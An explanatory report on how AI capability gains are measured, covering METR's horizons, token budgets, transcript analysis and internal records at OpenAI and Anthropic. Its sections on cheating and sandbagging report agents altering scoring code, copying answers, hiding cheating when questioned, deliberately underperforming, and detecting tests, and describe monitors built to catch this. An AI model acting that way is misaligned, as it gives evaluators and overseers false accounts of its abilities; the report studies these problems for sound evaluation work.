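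Nobody can calculate a doubling time from ratings like these, because the distance between "borderline" and "clearly below" can't be measured. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

The results are consistent with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use to train models to choose a research direction than to train them in coding or mathematics, because success may take months to confirm. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

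### What people and agents achieve for the same money

METR's time horizon has two other weaknesses. It counts each attempt as either a success or a failure, and it doesn't fully specify how much the model may spend on computing. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon" to address both. It applies to problems where solutions can be better or worse by degrees, such as making a program run faster. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

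METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate how much labor this took, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their contributions. They had spent around 140 hours on changes that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other contributions and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost about $2,500.

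METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each to speed up a version of the program that took 85.56 seconds. All six appeared to make progress, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Their final programs were no faster than the original when METR ran them again.

The agents could time their programs as often as they liked. Because running time varies slightly between runs, an agent that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best measured time is partly selecting for luck. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions. If random variation typically shifts a measured time by 0.2%, the best of 650 equally fast versions will look about 0.6% faster than average. METR guarded against this by re-running each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

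GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, which shortened the training time by roughly a second. All six agents would have failed a test that required, say, a 5% improvement. The continuous score still separated the two newest models from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 had one of $3,300. METR estimated that people with the full $10,000 would have saved about 4%. It concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress in the contest so far.

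Some of the gains were also less useful than they looked. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the target. But he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading, which it devised after studying the timing of each training step.

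The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizons would fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8, putting GPT-5.5 ahead instead of Opus 4.8. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizons would rise to $9,400 and $14,400. The percentage speedups do not depend on this estimate, so they are better evidence of a capability gain than the horizons.

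The speedrun is also only one problem, and developers have not said whether they train their models on it. METR found signs of such training when it started agents from a much older version of the program. For the main runs, it chose a version from March 2026 and believes the models did not know of later improvements. But other AI agents had already contributed to that version and may have left fewer easy improvements to find.

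## How test settings and transcript reading change the result

A model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on how the evaluator runs the test. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort they put into getting a model's best performance. They can vary:

- reasoning effort, which is how much the model may write while thinking before each answer or action
- the token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write during a whole attempt
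- its tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to them
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learns that an attempt has failed

Better elicitation raises the score without changing the model, so the rise is not a capability gain. Evaluators could mistake it for one if they give a new model ten times the old model's budget, and they could miss a real gain if they give both models too small a budget.

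### Repeated attempts

The formula behind Access@k, which covers several wordings of a question, also applies to several attempts at a task. If a model has a probability p of succeeding, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a new model raises the chance of solving a task in one attempt from 5% to 10%. A user who tries each model once will most likely see both fail. A tester who allows ten attempts will see the success rate rise from 40% to 65%.

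The second result is no stronger as statistical evidence, although it looks far more impressive. If each model makes ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks, comparing success rates per attempt gives a z-score of about 4.3, while comparing the shares of tasks solved at least once gives about 3.7. The extra attempts help because they provide more data and show what a persistent user could achieve.

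The formula assumes p stays the same on every attempt and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Applying it to a benchmark average also assumes every task is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true.

The formula was far off on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The formula predicts that it would solve 96% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Sol probably had little chance on most of the tasks it never solved, however often it tried. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so it could do tasks that were probably beyond Sol and was not just more reliable on the ones Sol could already do.

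Repeated attempts are also less useful if nobody can tell which one succeeded. In the AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit up to 999 answers during one attempt. Half the time, the model was told whether each answer was right, and otherwise only that the answer had been saved. Either way, it got credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

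Even the result without feedback is generous, because a real user would have to pick the right answer from the list. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Larger budgets

The same study measured the effect of raising the token budget. It ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

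| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

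The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

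Larger budgets also helped in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the study's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about five points each, so another five points would take roughly 100 million tokens.

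METR found less benefit from larger token budgets on its software tasks. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and reported that tokens beyond the first 5 million had only a modest effect.

More reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open-weight models did best on 60 competition mathematics problems with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and did worse with more. Those models are much weaker than the leading ones, which may behave differently. The scaffold also affects results. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

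### Why small budgets can hide new gains

AISI found that a task that takes people ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A small, fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only the newest models can do.

The institute estimated 80% time horizons on its smaller hacking challenges with two token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The leading models' horizon went from about three times the other model's to only about three and a half times, so evaluators would have seen the lead even with the smaller budget.

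The budget had a larger effect on the apparent pace of progress. Over the previous year, the trend among leading models was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, if horizons doubled every five months when measured with the small budget, they would double about every three months with the larger one.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also separates two improvements that an average combines: having more tasks within reach and solving those tasks more reliably. It counts a task as within reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This rules out most lucky successes, because a model with a 5% chance per attempt would meet the standard only about 2% of the time. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five. But the rising averages hide some losses. AISI reports that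 newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Test settings may also explain why measures disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: its general index, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code. It fitted eight types of curve to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well they predicted later ones.

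The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, showing no sign of acceleration.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may show no change of pace because of its test limits. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. This explanation fits the British finding that newer models gain more from large budgets. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a change of pace.

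WeirdML V2 also uses different problems from the other tests, so its limits on attempts and tools may not be the cause. Running old and new models on the same WeirdML problems with tools and more attempts would help settle this.

The acceleration on the other three measures may not extend to all kinds of work. Those measures focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models. This can't fully explain why WeirdML V2 differs, since software scores it too. Epoch AI also can't say how much of the acceleration came from reasoning itself, because developers increased computing budgets and reinforcement learning in the same few months.

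### Failures that have little to do with ability

A transcript can show why an attempt failed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting 71 hacking challenges. The agents were based on nine models. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the developer's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily, saying in about 30% of their messages that the task was impossible with the information available.

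A change in such habits can look like a capability gain. Suppose two models each solve half the tasks they try, but the old one refuses 30% of them and the new one refuses none. The old model scores 35% and the new one 50%, although they are equally skilled.

Transcripts can also reveal broken tests. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Language models reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers then checked the tasks themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy.

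On average, the 13 agents succeeded five times out of five on 20.8% of the tasks. When the faulty half of the tasks was removed, the average rose to 40.0%. If no agent had ever passed a faulty task all five times, the average would have doubled to 41.6%, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost nothing to the original score.

This procedure is risky because removing tasks that models fail will raise their scores even if some of those tasks are sound. METR warns of this in its own check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours and 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. The faults would have been a bigger problem for detecting gains if they had affected only one of the models.

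### Cheating and memorised answers

Some successes are also misleading. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, copied fixes from later versions of a program, or altered the code that scored them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores.

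Successful cheating in a few runs can change a result considerably. METR used a language model to check 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The checker flagged 27 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14, fewer than 4% of the total. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes.

By June 2026, the problem had become much worse. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

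| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The first method is METR's usual one, but it will be too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks without exploiting loopholes. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The third method gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. The trend is weak support, because an evaluator testing whether a model has broken it can't assume that it hasn't. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give a better answer.

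Kirgis and colleagues disagree with people who count a working shortcut as a sign of ability. They argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where the test's loophole may not exist. For example, an agent that copies a fix from a program's later version can't do that when the fix hasn't been written yet.

Answers memorised during training are harder to detect than cheating, because a transcript shows an agent searching for an answer, but an agent that remembers one may just write it down. Reviewers can look for correct answers that appear without the necessary work, but keeping the questions private is a better protection.

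There are usually too many transcripts for people to read them all, so the American centre CAISI built a system that uses language models to search them for cheating. METR's automated reviewer caught 95% of the known examples in a separate set, but nobody knows how many unfamiliar tricks such a reviewer would miss. Asking the models about cheating is less reliable: when AISI did so, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too, so a reviewer also needs to check their actions.

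### Signs that a model is holding back

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a very good result would count against it.

METR looked for such reasoning when it assessed GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in the results.

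For its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. The automated reviewer flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the reviewer had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could have missed some real ones. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified statement that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR called its evidence weak, but said it knew of no case in which similar models had hidden their programming ability from ordinary users.

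Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that each generation of OpenAI's models is better than the last at detecting tests. Evaluators can therefore be less confident that test results show what the models would do in real use.

### Abilities that few users will see

Hardly any user gives a model 50 million tokens, several attempts and a program that shows whether each answer is right, so heavy elicitation can seem to measure abilities that nobody will see in practice. This is a good objection for a company choosing a customer service assistant. Its customers need the right answer the first time, and a score based on the best of ten attempts would mislead the company.

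The objection is much weaker for risks such as hacking. At 50 million tokens, the runs in AISI's study with Irregular cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 per attempt, the average cost of a success is $200 if the model succeeds 5% of the time and $100 if it succeeds 10% of the time. A determined attacker could afford either and would usually know when an attack had worked. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford large token budgets. Better tools may also appear after a model's release, and AISI deliberately used simple methods that a skilled user might improve on.

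This reply is weaker when success is hard to recognise. Much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam depended on telling the model whether its answers were right, but a beginner following the model's advice in a laboratory might not know for days whether it had worked. For that kind of work, a test that gives no feedback and counts only the final answer is closer to real use.

Evaluators can test the old and new models at the same series of budgets and publish the whole curve, so that a customer can look at the results for small budgets and a security team at the results for large ones. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to work out how to predict results at the largest budgets from runs at smaller ones.

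## What records of real work inside AI companies show

An evaluator chooses a test's tasks, budget and scoring rule. When a company's own staff use a model at work, they choose the tasks, and nobody simplifies those tasks so that a program can score them. Records of this work can show whether a gain measured on a test also helps with jobs people needed done, and they might reveal a gain that no test covers.

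These records lack the controls of a test. The people who use a new model may differ from those who used the old one, may give it different work, and can step in partway through a task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If the first kind grows from 30% to 70% of its work, its overall success rate rises from 41% to 63%, even though the agent hasn't improved at either.

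AI companies hold nearly all of the records and mostly decide what the public sees. Two of the most detailed accounts so far are about OpenAI, which studied its own researchers, and Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data.

### How OpenAI scores its agents' work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI agent to judge whether a coding agent succeeded at the task a researcher gave it. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

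Both the success rate and the task length are therefore estimates, whereas METR scores its tests with programs and, for many tasks, measures length by timing people. Excluding uncertain outcomes could also bias the results. For example, the success rate will look too high if researchers tend to abandon failed sessions without comment.

OpenAI's November follow-up, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration*, compares March with October. Coding agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures do not continue the September series.

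The November figures count only work that the agent finished without human intervention, so some of the failures may have needed only a small correction. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. Even with only 50 independent tasks in each month, a change from 23% to 46% would give a z of about 2.5. A change in what researchers delegate, which OpenAI warns about, is harder to rule out. According to its September data, the mix of work changed between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, both of which agents do well. But researchers also handed over longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate.

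Better elicitation may have contributed too. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI lists several possible causes for the increase, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to the software around the models. Larger budgets raise scores on many tests, so they probably raise success on real work too.

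### Success by type of work

OpenAI also divided its results by type of work, as evaluators do with benchmarks. The table shows agents' estimated success without human help between 1 August and 18 October. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the study.

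| Type of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents complete about half of their shorter tasks overall, but they do worse on inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. They do better at watching training runs for problems. A manager who knew only the overall rate would misjudge how well agents do both kinds of work.

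Broader categories hide much of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures span 26 points, compared with 54 in the table.

The breakdown shows where agents succeed but not where they have improved, because it covers a single period. Task length may also explain part of the difference between 79% and 25%, if monitoring jobs are mostly short and serving code mostly takes days. To find a gain in one type of work, OpenAI would have to compare tasks of that type and of the same length in two periods. It could also weight both periods by the same mix of tasks, which would show how much of the overall rise came from changes in which tasks people delegate.

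Some abilities hardly appear in the records. High-level planning, for example, makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. If researchers don't trust an agent to plan, they won't ask it to, so an improvement in planning could go unnoticed until someone does.

Other records support the high figure for technical questions. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These records are useful because nobody designed them as a test, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model to score well on them. They don't show whether the agents' answers were right.

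### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the extracts in thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

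The scored models included three recent ones that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, these were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

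The result depends partly on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

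OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change elsewhere in the industry. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### Why public models could hide the change

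The newest models are the most informative about a recent change of pace, and outsiders often can't test them. The trend on METR's chart since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was about six points above the old trend. Two simple accounts could explain a lead of that size:

- Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, after which progress continued at the old pace.
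- Progress had been running at the new pace since October 2025.

Under the second account, the best model would be seven points above the old trend in April and 14 points above it by October. Under the first, it would be six points above in both months. An evaluator could therefore tell the two accounts apart much more easily with scores from October than with scores from April.

thezvi makes a similar point about the actual data. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change, but the internal models rule that out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That is a small change given the width of the interval, so the unreleased models matter more as evidence against a single jump than for their effect on the headline figure.

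The data could also reflect a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. According to Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the speedup at about 1.4 times. Ord reasons that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. This is a good objection to the figure of 1.9, but under either estimate Anthropic's models are still improving faster than before.

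Unreleased models aren't necessarily far ahead of public ones. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. That difference is about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

### What METR could not show

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted information. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

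Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster.

The redactions weaken the claim about causes most. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and the timing is consistent with AI being the cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. But other things could have changed in the same months. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration,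 and outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's timed trial with programmers is a reason to distrust such estimates, and METR says they are hard to interpret. The estimates could still be consistent with overall progress doubling in speed. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

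METR's index also consists mainly of well-specified tasks whose answers evaluators can check. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to less defined work, where it could be smaller. The index may also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that models' mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The index could miss a similar gain, even though it came from inside the company and included its best models.

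These uncertainties affected a safety decision. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data, according to Rodriguez. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

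Benchmark scores alone could not have shown which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, because the interval was too wide, at 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Company records can also support a much less dramatic conclusion. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that agents succeed 80% of the time only on very short real tasks, which he estimates at about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

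Naam compared these lengths with time horizons that forecasters had inferred from scores on capability indexes. The inferred horizon was roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one he found there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's published success rates suggest that the choice of 80% matters a lot. The calculation below assigns each group of tasks a typical length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. It then draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month.

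| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. The 80% horizon barely moved. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern when METR compared it with GPT-5. Naam is right that dependable automation at OpenAI has advanced slowly, but the same records show rapid progress on longer work.

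These horizons are rough. A curve through two points fits them exactly even if its shape is wrong, and the 80% figures are far below the two-to-eight-hour range used to calculate them. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, which is mildly reassuring, although the exact match is partly luck because of his adjustment.

### Why the lengths differ so much

The most natural reply to Naam is that the two measurements cover different tasks and different people. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates cover work inside a company whose staff know its systems. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce his discrepancies from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

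At the 50% mark, METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was about six hours, seven times the 51 minutes calculated for OpenAI's internal work in March. Familiarity could account for this whole difference. OpenAI's researchers may already have had a better model by March, in which case the true difference was larger.

Workplace tasks are also messier. Lee points out that they often connect with other tasks and involve other people, and that their goals can change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about whether finished work was done well. Agents perform worse on the messier of METR's own tasks, so they should also do worse in an office than on a clean test.

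Errors in the estimated task lengths could explain some of the remaining discrepancy. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of day-long ones. If a fifth of the tasks the company labels as 15 minutes would really take a day, the agent will appear to succeed at only 78% of 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon will look shorter than 15 minutes when it is really longer. Like odd failures on METR's shortest tasks, such errors flatten the whole curve, which distorts the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

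Naam's evidence could also mean that developers train models on work that resembles benchmarks, which raises test scores faster than usefulness. The faster growth of METR's horizon is consistent with this, and company records can't rule it out. But the records give little support to the stronger claim that the gains exist only on tests. Company records and tests both show that agents improved substantially during 2026, fail more often as tasks get longer, and remain weak where work requires judgement. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than its agents at choosing research directions and assessing code and data.

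On present evidence, differences in the tasks, the people and the required success rate explain most of the disagreement between OpenAI's estimates and METR's. OpenAI could check this by paying both its own engineers and skilled newcomers to do a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegate. The engineers' times would show how accurate OpenAI's estimates are, and the newcomers' times would give a time horizon comparable with METR's.
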